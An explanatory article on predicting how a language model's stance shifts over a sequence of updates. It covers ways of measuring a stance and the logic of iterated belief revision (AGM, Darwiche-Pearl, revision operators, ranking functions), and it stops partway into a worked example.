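# How predictable a language model's final stance is after a sequence of updates

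## What is being predicted, and from what

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on such models. People ask them for opinions and judgments as well as facts, and the answers can change during a conversation when a user argues back, a search tool returns an article, or a second model takes the other side in a debate. It is harder to forecast the later answer from how the model responds to one input at a time than to compare the two answers afterward.

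Suppose a model rates a ban on single-use plastics at 50, on a scale from 0 (complete opposition) to 100 (complete support). In a fresh conversation, it reads document A, which favours the ban, and rates it 60. In another fresh conversation, it reads only document B, which opposes the ban, and rates it 45. Adding the two changes to the initial rating predicts 55 after the model reads both documents. The actual rating may differ because B may rebut A's main argument, which could leave A with no effect, or because the model may lean towards whichever document it read last.

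The result of ten rounds of argument is even harder to predict, because a rise from 50 to 60 after one round fits more than one rule. If every round added 10 points, as document A did, the rating would reach 150, which the scale does not allow. If every round instead moved the rating half of the remaining distance towards 70, it would end just short of 70.

A *stance* is the position a model expresses on a stated question. An *update* is one new input that may change the stance: a message, an argument, a document, or the same question again. The *one-step response* is the stance the model takes after a single update from its starting condition, such as 60 after document A or 45 after document B. The *final stance* is the stance after the last update in a sequence.

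*Drift* is a change of stance or behaviour that builds up over a sequence, whether or not evidence justifies it. A model that moves from 50 to 80 has drifted, whether the cause was eight sound studies or a user's repeated complaints. *Path dependence* means that the final stance depends on the order or route of the updates, not only on which updates the model received. A model's stance is path dependent if it ends at 48 after document A and then document B, but at 57 after B and then A. If it ends at 55 either way, the stance still moved, but the order of these two documents made no difference.

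The route includes how the evidence is delivered as well as its order. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests of how models revise their beliefs, distinguishes two ways of delivering the same evidence. A model can receive everything so far in one fresh prompt, or receive the pieces turn by turn in a running conversation, where its own replies stay in view and may influence its next answer.

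### The context changes and the weights do not

A chat model answers from its *context*, which is all the text available to it when it answers, including its own earlier replies. It keeps no separate running opinion between turns. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for software developers, describes each request to a model as independent and stateless, so to continue a conversation, the developer sends the earlier messages and replies along with the new message. Both OpenAI and Anthropic also offer to store the conversation as a convenience, but OpenAI still bills the earlier text as input. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, developers can write the model's earlier replies themselves. Researchers can therefore place a model at the tenth turn of a conversation it never had and see how it answers.

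The model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it turns one text into another, stay the same throughout. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that deployed models learn nothing from their conversations with users, and that a "memory" feature only looks up stored text and adds it to the context. Research systems can be exceptions. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) concerns models that edit their own weights. In ordinary assistants, a change of stance within a conversation comes from the text and from chance in how the model picks words.

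In one sense, the final stance is always predictable, because anyone who has the model and the full text of the sequence can run the model on that text and look at the answer. It would be valuable to predict the stance without running the full sequence. Testing each of ten documents on its own takes ten tests, but a model can read the same ten documents in 3,628,800 different orders, and nobody will test them all. A conversation that hasn't taken place yet can't be tested this way either, because there is no text to run.

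The context can also differ from the full transcript. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes a system that drops the model's hidden reasoning from earlier turns, and an option that replaces the older parts of a long conversation with a summary. OpenAI lets some of its models carry earlier reasoning forward. So two conversations with the same visible messages can give the model different text to answer from, and a summary can change the text a stance is based on even when nobody has offered a new argument.

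### Four ways to measure a stance

The simplest measure is a *stated choice*, where the model picks "support" or "oppose". This is easy to count but coarse, because a model that moves from barely to strongly in favour gives the same answer both times. A forced choice also hides indecision, so the tests in *Mind the Gap* (2026) also offer the options "equal preference" and "depends".

A *rating* shows smaller movements. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral. Before averaging, it reverses the sign of some changes so that a positive number always means movement away from the model's initial side. The average therefore measures how far models moved from their initial side, but not which side of the question gained. It also can't include the model in the plastics example, which starts at exactly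 50 and so has no initial side.

Researchers can also read the *answer probability*, the chance the model gives to each possible answer. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and before each one it computes a probability for every possible token. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) uses a seven-point scale of agreement and reads the probabilities of the digits 1 to 7 where the answer begins. These probabilities can reveal a difference that a single rating hides. On a scale from 0 to 100, an average of 50 may come from a model that nearly always answers 50, or from one that answers 0 half the time and 100 the other half, and there is no reason to expect the next document to move both the same way.

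Some companies do not release token probabilities. In those cases, *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) estimates them from ten repeated answers. If a model would answer "support" half of the time, an estimate from ten answers has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so a real shift of 10 points would be hard to distinguish from sampling error. A model may also favour whichever option is labelled "A", so Samanta and colleagues ask the same question several times, moving each answer through every position, and combine the results.

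The probability a model states when asked is a different quantity from the one computed from its token probabilities. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) contrasts the two using the example of a shopper buying diapers. The model either picks a brand, in which case the researchers read the probabilities behind the pick, or states as percentages how likely it would be to buy each brand.

The last measure is *action*. Geng and colleagues give a model a task and a set of tools, where each choice of tool implies a position. For example, a model that has expressed support for veganism may or may not book the vegan restaurant. Action often matters most in practice, but it has to be interpreted, and Geng and colleagues used a second language model to judge which position an action reflected.

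These measures can disagree, as experiments on long conversations have found for statements and actions. One possible reason is noise. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) treats a belief as a hidden quantity that every answer reflects with some noise. Another is that each kind of question may have its own threshold. For example, a model might act in favour of the ban only when its rating is above 65. Document A alone would raise the rating from 50 to 60, and so would document C, so neither would change the action. Together they might raise it to 70, which would change the action. A forecaster who had recorded only the model's actions after each single document would have had no warning of this.

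There may also be no single quantity behind the answers. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) object to merging ratings, forced choices and values inferred from free text into one profile, because this assumes that they all express the same stable preference. Smolin and Wilder propose testing whether an observer can predict a model's answers to some questions about a case from its answers to others, as should be possible if the model acts as though it held one belief. On this view, a good measure of stance predicts what the model will do when asked a different question.

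Even a perfect measure of the present stance can miss how far the next update will move it. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a coin. An ideal reasoner who at first considers every possible bias equally likely, and who then sees *k* heads in *n* tosses, gives heads on the next toss a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give 0.5. After eight more heads in a row, the reasoner who had seen two tosses moves to 10/12, or about 0.83, while the reasoner who had seen forty moves only to 29/50, or 0.58. The paper calls the present prediction the *content* of a belief, and the number of new observations that prediction is worth the belief's *weight*. The rating of 50 in the plastics example measures only content, and may rest on long acquaintance with the arguments or on very little.

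### What kind of prediction

A forecast can concern one conversation or the average over many. Chat models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same model given the same documents may reply differently each time, and each reply becomes part of the context for the next. If half of all conversations end at 80 and half at 40, the average of 60 may be perfectly predictable even though no conversation ends there. That average is useful to a company that wants to know how its product leans over a million conversations, but not much use to a user in the middle of one.

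It also matters whether the forecaster knows the coming updates. Geng and colleagues study four activities that differ in this respect. When a model reads assigned documents, the sequence is fixed in advance. When it researches a topic on the web, it chooses what to read, so its current leaning may influence what it reads next. In debate and persuasion, the other party reacts to the model's replies. If the updates are unknown, the forecaster has to predict them as well as the model's responses, and an error about one message can make the later predictions wrong too.

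A forecast can leave out the starting stance only if the updates shrink the initial differences between models to almost nothing. Under the earlier rule, each round moves the rating half of the remaining distance towards 70. After ten rounds, a model that began at 50 stands at 69.98 and one that began at 10 stands at 69.94, so anyone who knows the rule can forecast the final rating closely without knowing the start. If each round adds one point instead, the same two models end at 60 and 20. The original gap of 40 points never closes, so the forecast needs the starting stance.

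### What a prediction has to beat

A forecast deserves credit only if it does better than a method that requires no insight. The simplest such method is to predict *no change*, that is, that the final stance will equal the starting stance (50 in the example). This can be hard to beat. If nine stances in ten stay where they were, "no change" is right 90 per cent of the time, and a sophisticated method with 88 per cent accuracy is worse. Error size needs the same comparison, since missing the final rating by 4 points on average is good if "no change" misses by 12 but no improvement if "no change" also misses by 4.

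The other baseline is to *add up the single effects*, using only the one-step responses. If the starting rating is 50, and document A alone raises it by 10 while document B alone lowers it by 5, the forecast is 55. Comparing a more complicated method with this baseline shows whether that method has learned anything about how updates combine. Addition has several weaknesses. The sum can fall outside the rating scale, although adding in log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation) avoids this. Two documents that report the same survey contain less evidence than their separate effects suggest. In the model in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026), a message can also change how much the receiver's earlier leaning counts, which plain addition leaves out. Still, where updates are few, small and unrelated, addition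 may be hard to improve on.

### Conditions that would make it possible

Whether a better forecast is possible depends on how a model's responses relate to one another over a sequence of updates. There are five relevant conditions from logic, probability theory and the theory of random processes, and each would make some part of the forecast easier if it held.

- *Reduction to single revisions* holds if a whole sequence of updates has the same effect as one suitably chosen update, so that a rule for single steps also covers the sequence.
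- *Order-independence* holds if the same updates lead to the same final stance in any arrangement or, in the version that *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses, to the same reported probability.
- *No expected drift* holds if the possible next stances, weighted by their probabilities, average out to the present one, which makes "no change" the right forecast of the average even when single conversations move a long way.
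- *Settling to a fixed point* occurs if repeated updates of one kind carry the stance to a value that further updates of that kind leave unchanged, much as *Drift No More?* (2025) models drift in long conversations as a process with an equilibrium.
- *Dependence on the present state alone* holds if the chances of each next stance follow from where the model stands now, whatever route brought it there.

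## How a single belief revision works and why it does not settle the next one

If a sequence of updates could be reduced to single revisions, a forecaster would need only a theory of single revisions. Logicians have had one since 1985, when Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the AGM model, named after their initials. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the model and its offshoots still form the core of the field. The AGM model describes an ideal reasoner, not a language model. Given the right information about that reasoner, it determines what the reasoner believes after one new input but leaves the response to a second largely open. The reasons for that gap apply to any agent that changes its mind more than once.

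### Belief sets and the AGM postulates

A *belief set* contains everything an agent believes at one moment. It is closed under logical consequence, which means it includes everything that follows from those beliefs. An agent who believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* therefore also believes that either Shakespeare or Dickens wrote it. Nobody works out every consequence of their beliefs. The philosopher Isaac Levi took a belief set to contain what an agent is committed to believing, which is more than the agent has in mind.

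The agent can change its belief set in three ways. *Expansion* adds a sentence and its consequences and removes nothing. *Contraction* removes a sentence, along with enough others that the sentence no longer follows. *Revision* adds a sentence and removes others where consistency requires it. Six basic postulates govern the revision of a belief set by a sentence *p*:

- *Closure*: the result is again closed under logical consequence.
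- *Success*: the agent believes *p* afterwards.
- *Inclusion*: the agent gains no beliefs beyond those that expansion by *p* would have given it.
- *Vacuity*: if *p* does not contradict the old beliefs, the agent keeps them all and adds *p*.
- *Consistency*: the new beliefs are consistent, unless *p* contradicts itself.
- *Extensionality*: logically equivalent inputs have the same result.

Two supplementary postulates, *superexpansion* and *subexpansion*, together require that if *q* is compatible with what the agent believes after learning *p*, the agent ends up with the same beliefs whether it learns "*p* and *q*" at once or learns *p* and then simply adds *q*.

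Success is the most controversial of these postulates. A reasoner may find a statement too implausible to ever believe, and a language model can likewise reject what a user tells it. Later theories allow for this. In *credibility-limited revision*, for example, the agent revises its beliefs only when it considers the new sentence credible.

The AGM model also assumes that the world stays the same while the agent learns about it. Suppose an agent knows that either a book or a magazine is on the table, but not both. If someone tells it that the book is there, it should conclude that the magazine isn't. But if they say they have just put a book on the table, the magazine may still be there too. The AGM model covers only the first kind of message. In a conversation with a language model, an update could be either kind.

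### Revision as a move through ranked situations

The postulates alone do not determine the result of a revision. If an agent believes both *p* and *q* and then learns that at least one of them is false, it must give up something, but the postulates leave open what. A *plausibility ordering* fixes the choice in advance. It ranks the possible situations, each of which settles every basic question, from most to least plausible, with ties allowed. The agent believes whatever is true in all the top-ranked situations. To revise by *p*, it finds the most plausible situations in which *p* is true and believes whatever is true in all of those. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon proved that a way of revising beliefs obeys the AGM postulates exactly when it works like this, as Booth and Meyer (2011) recount in *Admissible and Restrained Revision*.

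For example, let *p* be "the plastics ban reduces litter" and *q* be "the plastics ban raises food prices". There are four situations. Suppose an agent ranks them in this order:

1. not-*p*, not-*q*
2. not-*p*, *q*
3. *p*, not-*q*
4. *p*, *q*

At first the agent believes that the ban neither reduces litter nor raises prices. If it learns *p*, it moves to the third situation and believes that the ban reduces litter without raising prices. If it learns *q* instead, it moves to the second situation and believes that the ban raises prices without reducing litter.

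Two agents with the same beliefs can differ in how they rank the situations those beliefs rule out. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently. Bob infers the second from the first and his belief that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. Both then learn that the party will not support it. Abe still expects Smith to vote for the subsidy, but Bob now expects her not to.

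A theory of repeated revision therefore has to start from an *epistemic state*, which is the belief set together with whatever determines how the agent would revise it. *On Definite Iterated Belief Revision with Belief Algebras* (2025) likewise argues that the AGM representation of beliefs is unsuitable for repeated revision, and that an epistemic state, in the form of a ranking of situations, takes its place.

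### What one-step responses reveal

An observer can recover an agent's whole ranking from its one-step responses. To compare two situations, the observer tells the agent that one of them is real, without saying which. The agent ranks the situation it settles on higher, or ranks the two equally if it remains undecided between them. Each test has to start from the same epistemic state, much as a researcher would open a new conversation for each document. Two claims give four situations and six pairs to test, and ten claims give 1,024 situations and 523,776 pairs. Jin and Thielscher (2006), in *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised*, confirm that when the language has finitely many basic sentences, only one ranking fits a given pattern of responses.

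However, knowing the ranking before the first input is not enough to know the ranking after it. The AGM postulates fix only the top tier of the new ranking, which must consist of the most plausible *p*-situations. The order of everything below can change. In an example from Booth and Meyer, an agent believes that at least one of *p* and *q* is true, and ranks "neither" last. It learns *p*, and then learns that *p* is false. Given its initial ranking, one would expect it to conclude that *q* is true. But the AGM postulates allow it to swap "*q* without *p*" and "neither" while learning *p*, and it then concludes that *q* is false. The swap can even depend on whether the first message is "*p*" or "not not *p*", although the two are logically equivalent. Booth and Meyer therefore propose a stronger postulate, under which equivalent messages must produce the same new ranking.

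The *amnesic* agent also satisfies every AGM postulate. Whenever an input contradicts its beliefs, it discards all of them and believes only the input and what follows from it. For example, if an input contradicted one of its beliefs about litter, it would also lose all its beliefs about prices.

### The Darwiche-Pearl postulates

In *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, Darwiche and Pearl (1997) argued that the AGM postulates permit improper responses to sequences of observations, and proposed four more postulates. In their framework, revision takes an epistemic state and an input and returns a new epistemic state, which can then receive the next input.

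Write Ψ for an epistemic state, Ψ ∗ *p* for the state after revision by *p*, and B(Ψ) for the belief set that belongs to Ψ. The agent learns *p* first and *q* second. The postulates are:

- **C1**: If *q* entails *p*, then B((Ψ ∗ *p*) ∗ *q*) = B(Ψ ∗ *q*).
- **C2**: If *q* entails not-*p*, then B((Ψ ∗ *p*) ∗ *q*) = B(Ψ ∗ *q*).
- **C3**: If B(Ψ ∗ *q*) contains *p*, then B((Ψ ∗ *p*) ∗ *q*) contains *p*.
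- **C4**: If B(Ψ ∗ *q*) does not contain not-*p*, then B((Ψ ∗ *p*) ∗ *q*) does not contain not-*p*.

C1 and C2 describe two cases in which an agent that receives two messages should believe what it would have believed on hearing only the second. C1 applies when the second message is more specific than the first, as when the agent learns that the ban reduces litter and then that it reduces litter by half. C2 applies when the second message contradicts the first, as when the agent learns that the ban reduces litter and then that it does not.

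Because C1 and C2 are equalities, a forecaster who knows that either applies can find the complete belief set after both steps from a single test with the later input. C3 and C4 guarantee much less. They constrain only the agent's stance on *p*, and only when a test with *q* alone has a certain result. Under C3, if the agent would believe *p* after learning *q* alone, it will still believe *p* after learning *p* and then *q*. Under C4, if learning *q* alone would not make the agent reject *p*, learning *p* first will not change that, though the agent may still end up undecided about *p*.

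Each postulate is equivalent to a condition on the ranking. When the agent learns *p*, C1 keeps the order among the *p*-situations and C2 keeps the order among the not-*p* situations. C3 keeps a *p*-situation ahead of any not-*p* situation it was already ahead of, and C4 keeps it at least level with any it was at least level with. Together, the postulates allow the *p*-situations to move up relative to the not-*p* situations but not down, and they don't determine how far.

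Booth and Chandler, in *The Irreducibility of Iterated to Single Revision*, prove that, given the AGM postulates, all four amount to one statement with three cases:

- If the agent ends up believing *p*, it believes exactly what it would have believed on learning "*p* and *q*" in one step.
- If it ends up believing not-*p*, it believes exactly what it would have believed on learning *q* alone.
- If it ends up undecided about *p*, it believes exactly what those two one-step belief sets have in common.

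If an agent obeys the postulates, a forecaster who knows all its one-step responses needs only one more fact, the agent's final stance on *p*. Sometimes the one-step responses determine that too. If *q* is compatible with what the agent believes after learning *p*, vacuity applies at the second step, and the agent keeps *p* and adds *q*. If the agent would have believed *p* on learning *q* alone, C3 preserves *p*. If *q* entails not-*p*, the agent must finish with not-*p*. The difficult cases are those where *q* conflicts with what the agent believes after learning *p*, although *q* and *p* could both be true.

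### The dispute over C2

Jin and Thielscher report that almost everyone accepts C1, and that C2 is the main source of dispute over how to study repeated revision. Michael Freund and Daniel Lehmann were the first to point out that C2 cannot hold if the response to an input depends on the belief set alone. For example, suppose one agent believes only *q* and another believes only not-*q*. Both learn "*p* and *q*", so they now have the same belief set. Both then learn not-*p*, which contradicts the previous message. By C2, each agent must believe what it would have believed if it had learned not-*p* at the start, so the first ends with *q* and the second with not-*q*. The agents had identical beliefs before the last message but responded to it differently, because their rankings still reflect their different starting beliefs.

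The main objection to C2 is an example by Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez. An agent starts out knowing nothing about the adder and multiplier in an electric circuit. It learns that both work, and then that the adder does not. Because the second message contradicts the first, C2 requires the agent to believe only what it would have believed after hearing the second message alone. The agent must therefore stop believing that the multiplier works, even though the second message was only about the adder.

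Jin and Thielscher reply that the example treats two pieces of information as one. In their view, an agent that learns "the adder and the multiplier are working" in a single revision takes it as an indivisible claim, and if that claim turns out to be false, the agent cannot tell from it which half was false. If the agent learns about the adder and the multiplier in separate messages, it can keep its belief about the multiplier without violating C2, provided it also obeys a postulate they call *independence*. They also argue more generally that, since everyone accepts that learning *p* should not reorder the *p*-situations among themselves, it is hard to see why it should reorder the not-*p* situations.

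The reply rescues C2 but makes the postulate harder to apply outside logic. For a document containing forty claims, C2 gives a different forecast depending on whether the document counts as one input or forty. Neither the document nor the postulate specifies which count is right. Some researchers prefer a weaker requirement. *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery* accepts C3 and C4 but not the whole set of postulates, and arrives at conditions that together resemble a weakened C2.

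Giving up C2 entirely would have a drawback, because it is the only one of the four that excludes the amnesic agent. Jin and Thielscher show that this agent satisfies C1, C3 and C4. Suppose it believes "*p* or *q*", learns *p*, and then learns not-*p*. The contradiction makes it discard everything else, including "*p* or *q*", so it has no view on *q*. If it had learned not-*p* without first learning *p*, it would have concluded *q*, and C2 requires it to reach the same conclusion after both messages.

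### Three ways to rebuild the ranking

A *revision operator* is a complete rule for getting from one epistemic state to the next. Three well-known operators satisfy all the AGM and Darwiche-Pearl postulates but differ in how many situations they move when the agent learns *p*.

*Natural revision*, usually credited to Craig Boutilier, moves the most plausible *p*-situations to the top and keeps everything else in the same order. It changes the ranking as little as the postulates allow. Boutilier's theorem on reducing a sequence of revisions to a single one is about this operator.

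*Restrained revision*, which Booth and Meyer developed with Samir Chopra, also moves the most plausible *p*-situations to the top, and it breaks any tie further down between a *p*-situation and a not-*p* situation in favour of *p*. *Iterated belief revision* (2025) proves that restrained and natural revision give the same result when all the *p*-situations share one tier, because they all move to the top together.

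*Lexicographic revision*, which Abhaya Nayak introduced, moves every *p*-situation above every not-*p* situation and keeps the order within each group. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) notes that these conditions allow only one new ranking. No operator that satisfies the postulates changes the ranking more.

Booth and Chandler derive a two-step formula for each operator. Under all three, the agent ends with the beliefs it would have had after learning either "*p* and *q*" at once or *q* alone. The operators differ in when they give the first result.

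| Operator | The agent ends as if it had learned "*p* and *q*" at once when... |
|---|---|
| Natural | *q* is compatible with its beliefs after learning *p* alone |
| Restrained | *q* is compatible with its beliefs after learning *p* alone, or *p* is compatible with its beliefs after learning *q* alone |
| Lexicographic | *p* and *q* are logically compatible |

A forecaster who knows the revision operator can calculate the result of two steps from single steps, but observing single steps is not enough to identify the operator.

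### First example: the same one-step answers, opposite final stances

In the earlier plastics ban example, *p* means that the ban reduces litter and *q* means that it raises food prices. The agent ranks the four situations in the order neither, *q* only, *p* only, then both. It learns *p* and then *q*.

| Operator | Ranking after learning *p*, most plausible first | Final belief after learning *q* |
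|---|---|---|
| Natural | *p* only; neither; *q* only; both | *q* and not-*p* |
| Restrained | *p* only; neither; *q* only; both | *q* and not-*p* |
| Lexicographic | *p* only; both; neither; *q* only | *p* and *q* |

Natural and restrained revision give the same ranking here because there are no ties to break. The most plausible *q*-situation in that ranking is "*q* only", so the agent gives up its new belief about litter. Lexicographic revision moves "both" above "*q* only", so the agent keeps the belief.

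All three versions of the agent start with the same ranking, so they give the same answer to any single input. After learning *p*, they have the same beliefs, namely that the ban reduces litter and does not raise prices. They differ only at the second step.

The four postulates do not determine which outcome occurs. *q* entails neither *p* nor not-*p*, so C1 and C2 do not apply. On learning *q* alone, the agent would believe not-*p*, so C3 and C4 do not apply either. The postulates also allow a third outcome, in which an operator raises "both" just far enough to tie with "*q* only" and the agent ends up undecided about litter. A language model could therefore satisfy every postulate that a test set such as AGM-Bench might check, and its one-step responses would still not determine its final stance.

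Logicians have disagreed about what an agent should believe after two revisions. In an example by Nayak and colleagues that Jin and Thielscher discuss, an agent believes that Tweety is a singing bird. It sees no strong connection between singing and being a bird, and would keep either belief if it lost the other. It learns that Tweety is not a bird, and later that Tweety does not sing. Nayak and colleagues hold that the only reasonable conclusion is that Tweety neither sings nor is a bird, which is the lexicographic result. Jin and Thielscher disagree, because if the agent began with a firm belief that Tweety is a bird if it does not sing, this belief may be stronger than the recent news that Tweety is not a bird. The agent could then reasonably return to believing that Tweety is a bird when it learns that Tweety does not sing. The description of the case does not specify how firm that initial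 belief is, and a record of the agent's answers after single updates would not show it either.

### Second example: a tie

Now suppose the agent ranks "neither" as most plausible, "*p* only" second, and "both" and "*q* only" tied for last. It again learns *p* and then *q*.

| Operator | Ranking after learning *p*, most plausible first | Final belief after learning *q* |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | *p* only; neither; both tied with *q* only | *q*, undecided about *p* |
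| Restrained | *p* only; neither; both; *q* only | *p* and *q* |
| Lexicographic | *p* only; both; neither; *q* only | *p* and *q* |

In this case, the agent would be undecided about *p* if it learned only *q*. C4 therefore rules out a final belief in not-*p*, but the agent could still end up either undecided or believing *p*.

Booth and Meyer propose a postulate to close that gap. It strengthens C3 and C4 by requiring the agent to believe *p* after learning *p* and then *q*, unless learning *q* alone would lead it to believe not-*p*. Jin and Thielscher independently proposed the same postulate, which they call independence. It requires the agent in the second example to keep *p*, which rules out natural revision. It does not apply to the first example, where learning *q* alone would have led the agent to believe not-*p*.

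The best-known argument for the stronger postulate is a story by Darwiche and Pearl. Someone sees a strange animal and takes it for a bird. As it comes closer, they see that it is red. An expert then examines it and concludes that it is not a bird. Under natural revision, the observer must now stop believing that the animal is red. Before seeing its colour, they considered a red non-bird and a non-red non-bird equally plausible, and natural revision kept the two tied after they saw red. Since being a bird has little to do with being red, this is a strong case against natural revision as a general standard of rationality, though actual agents might still revise their beliefs this way.

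### Why no operator is always right

The choice between restrained and lexicographic revision is less clear. Booth and Meyer show why with two stories that have the same logical form. In one, a tourist in a wildlife park clearly sees a red creature. A bystander with local knowledge says that since it is red, it must be a bird. The creature then comes closer and is plainly not a bird. The tourist should still believe that it is red and reject the bystander's rule, as restrained revision requires. In the other, the creature only seems to be red, and the remark comes from an expert on birds. Someone standing nearer then reports that the creature is not a bird. It is more reasonable here to trust the expert and conclude that the creature was never red, as lexicographic revision requires.

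In both stories, the observer comes to believe the same three sentences in the same order. The stories differ in how clearly the observer saw the colour and how much the speaker knew. A ranking of situations by plausibility can reflect a source's reliability only through its effect on how the situations are ordered.

Another example counts against restrained revision. A teacher believes that one of the boys in a class won a mathematics competition. The teacher interviews the boys in turn, and each says that either he or one of the girls won. Under restrained revision, the teacher ends up believing that the last boy interviewed won, so the conclusion depends on the order of the interviews. Under lexicographic revision, the teacher concludes that a girl won, the only answer consistent with everything the boys said.

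Booth and Meyer conclude that in most cases an agent should not use the same operator for every revision. The right operator depends on the context, the strength of the beliefs involved and the source of the information. This advice is sensible, but following it makes the agent harder to predict, because someone who has identified the operator behind one pair of messages cannot assume that the agent will use it for the next pair.

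### Recording how firmly an agent believes

An ordering shows which of two situations is more plausible, but not by how much. In 1988, Wolfgang Spohn proposed giving each situation a number instead. In Jin and Thielscher's version, the most plausible situations have rank 0, and less plausible ones have higher ranks. The agent believes whatever is true in every situation of rank 0. The firmness of a belief is the rank of the most plausible situation in which it is false.

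Jin and Thielscher also give a rule for revising the ranks. When the agent learns *p* from evidence of strength *m*, it lowers the ranks of all *p*-situations by the same amount, so that the lowest reaches 0, and raises the ranks of all not-*p* situations by *m*. The rule satisfies the AGM postulates, as well as C1 to C4 and their own postulate of independence.

Consider two agents that both have the ordering from the first example, but with different gaps. They learn *p* from evidence of strength 3.

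| Situation | First agent, before | First agent, after *p* | Second agent, before | Second agent, after *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| *q* only | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| *p* only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 3 | 1 | 9 | 7 |

The two agents then learn *q*. For the first agent, the most plausible remaining situation is "both", with rank 1, so it still believes *p*. For the second, it is "*q* only", with rank 4, so it stops believing *p*. The result also depends on the strength of the first message, *p*. At strength 6, the second agent would have ended undecided about *p*, because both *q*-situations would have had rank 7. At any greater strength, it would have kept believing *p*.

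The two agents order the situations identically, so they believe the same things after any single input. Measuring how firmly they hold those beliefs could distinguish them in advance. For example, if each learned only *q*, with strength 3, both would believe not-*p*, the first with firmness 2 and the second with firmness 5. Responses to a single input are therefore more informative when they include firmness, but a forecaster would still need to know the rule for changing the ranks.

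That rule is also a choice. Under Jin and Thielscher's rule, the strength of repeated evidence adds up, which they consider appropriate when several independent sources report the same thing. Under Spohn's original rule, the firmness of the new belief equals the strength of the latest evidence. If an agent that starts out believing not-*p* hears *p* ten times, each time with strength 3, it ends up believing *p* with firmness 30 under Jin and Thielscher's rule and 3 under Spohn's.

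## Whether a sequence of revisions can be reduced to single ones

Agents that share a ranking but use different revision operators can end with different beliefs after the same two messages. It may still be possible to forecast a sequence from single steps, because there may be only one correct operator, or the forecaster may already know which one an agent uses. According to the *reductionist thesis*, once the operator is fixed, an agent's responses to single revisions of its initial state determine what it will believe after a sequence of them. In a weaker form, those responses only constrain the final beliefs. Anyone who accepts the Darwiche-Pearl postulates accepts the weaker form, but logicians disagree about the stronger one.

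### Three principles of reduction

Booth and Chandler distinguish three versions of the strong thesis. In each, Ψ and Ψ′ are epistemic states that change under the same revision operator.

- **RED1**: If B(Ψ) = B(Ψ′), then B(Ψ ∗ *p*) = B(Ψ′ ∗ *p*).
- **RED2**: If B(Ψ ∗ *r*) = B(Ψ′ ∗ *r*) for every *r* built from *p* and *q* with "and", "or" and "not", then B((Ψ ∗ *p*) ∗ *q*) = B((Ψ′ ∗ *p*) ∗ *q*).
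- **RED3**: If B(Ψ ∗ *r*) = B(Ψ′ ∗ *r*) for every sentence *r* on any subject, then B((Ψ ∗ *p*) ∗ *q*) = B((Ψ′ ∗ *p*) ∗ *q*).

Under RED1, an agent's belief set alone would determine its response to the next message. Almost nobody accepts this. Abe and Bob are a counterexample because they had the same beliefs about the steel subsidy but responded differently to the same news.

RED1 entails RED2. If two agents respond the same way to every combination of *p* and *q*, they have the same beliefs after learning *p*, so by RED1 they would respond the same way to *q* next. RED2 entails RED3, because agents who respond the same way to every message also respond the same way to every combination of *p* and *q*.

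RED3, the weakest of the three, would still cover sequences of any length. Suppose it holds and two agents respond alike to every single message. Then they also respond alike to every pair of messages. So after both have learned *p*, they still respond alike to every single message, and RED3 applies again.

Booth and Chandler describe RED2 as widely but tacitly accepted. Natural, restrained and lexicographic revision all entail it, although they differ on what the final beliefs should be.

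### One-step responses as conditional beliefs

Philosophers often connect revision with "if" sentences through the *Ramsey test*, by which an agent accepts "if *p*, then *r*" exactly when it would believe *r* after revising its beliefs by *p*. A one-step response is therefore a set of simple conditional beliefs, while a two-step response corresponds to a nested conditional, "if *p*, then if *q*, then *r*". The reductionist thesis is then that an agent's simple conditionals determine its nested ones.

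If a sequence of revisions could be reduced to single ones, a forecaster would have far fewer cases to test. With two claims, there are 15 messages that differ in meaning and do not contradict themselves, which gives 15 single revisions to test, but 225 sequences of two messages and 3,375 sequences of three.

The philosophers Ernest Adams and Isaac Levi both proposed reading the nested conditional as "if *p* and *q*, then *r*". This often works, but not when the second message corrects the first. Boutilier (1992), in *Sequences of Revisions*, gives the example of an engineer looking for a fault in a machine. One test suggests that component A is faulty, and a later test suggests that the fault is in component B instead. The engineer cannot sensibly believe both results, but the earlier test may still affect how they should interpret the later one.

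### Boutilier's theorem

Boutilier proved that, under natural revision, any sequence of messages leaves an agent with the same beliefs as some single message would. That message is always a conjunction of some of the messages in the sequence.

The procedure for finding the equivalent single message takes the messages in order. For each new message, it searches back through the beliefs the agent held after each earlier message, starting with the latest, and stops at the first set that does not contradict the new message. It then joins the new message to the single message equivalent to the sequence up to that earlier point. If every earlier set contradicts the new message, the new message is itself the equivalent.

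The method works because natural revision leaves the order of everything below the new top tier unchanged. The next layer is whatever remains of the previous top tier, and so on down to the initial ranking. The agent searches these layers from the top for one compatible with the new message.

The agent from the earlier example ranks the four situations about the plastics ban in the order neither, *q* only, *p* only, both, where *p* means that the ban reduces litter and *q* means that it raises food prices. It receives four messages.

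| Message | Latest earlier beliefs that do not contradict it | Equivalent single message | Beliefs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
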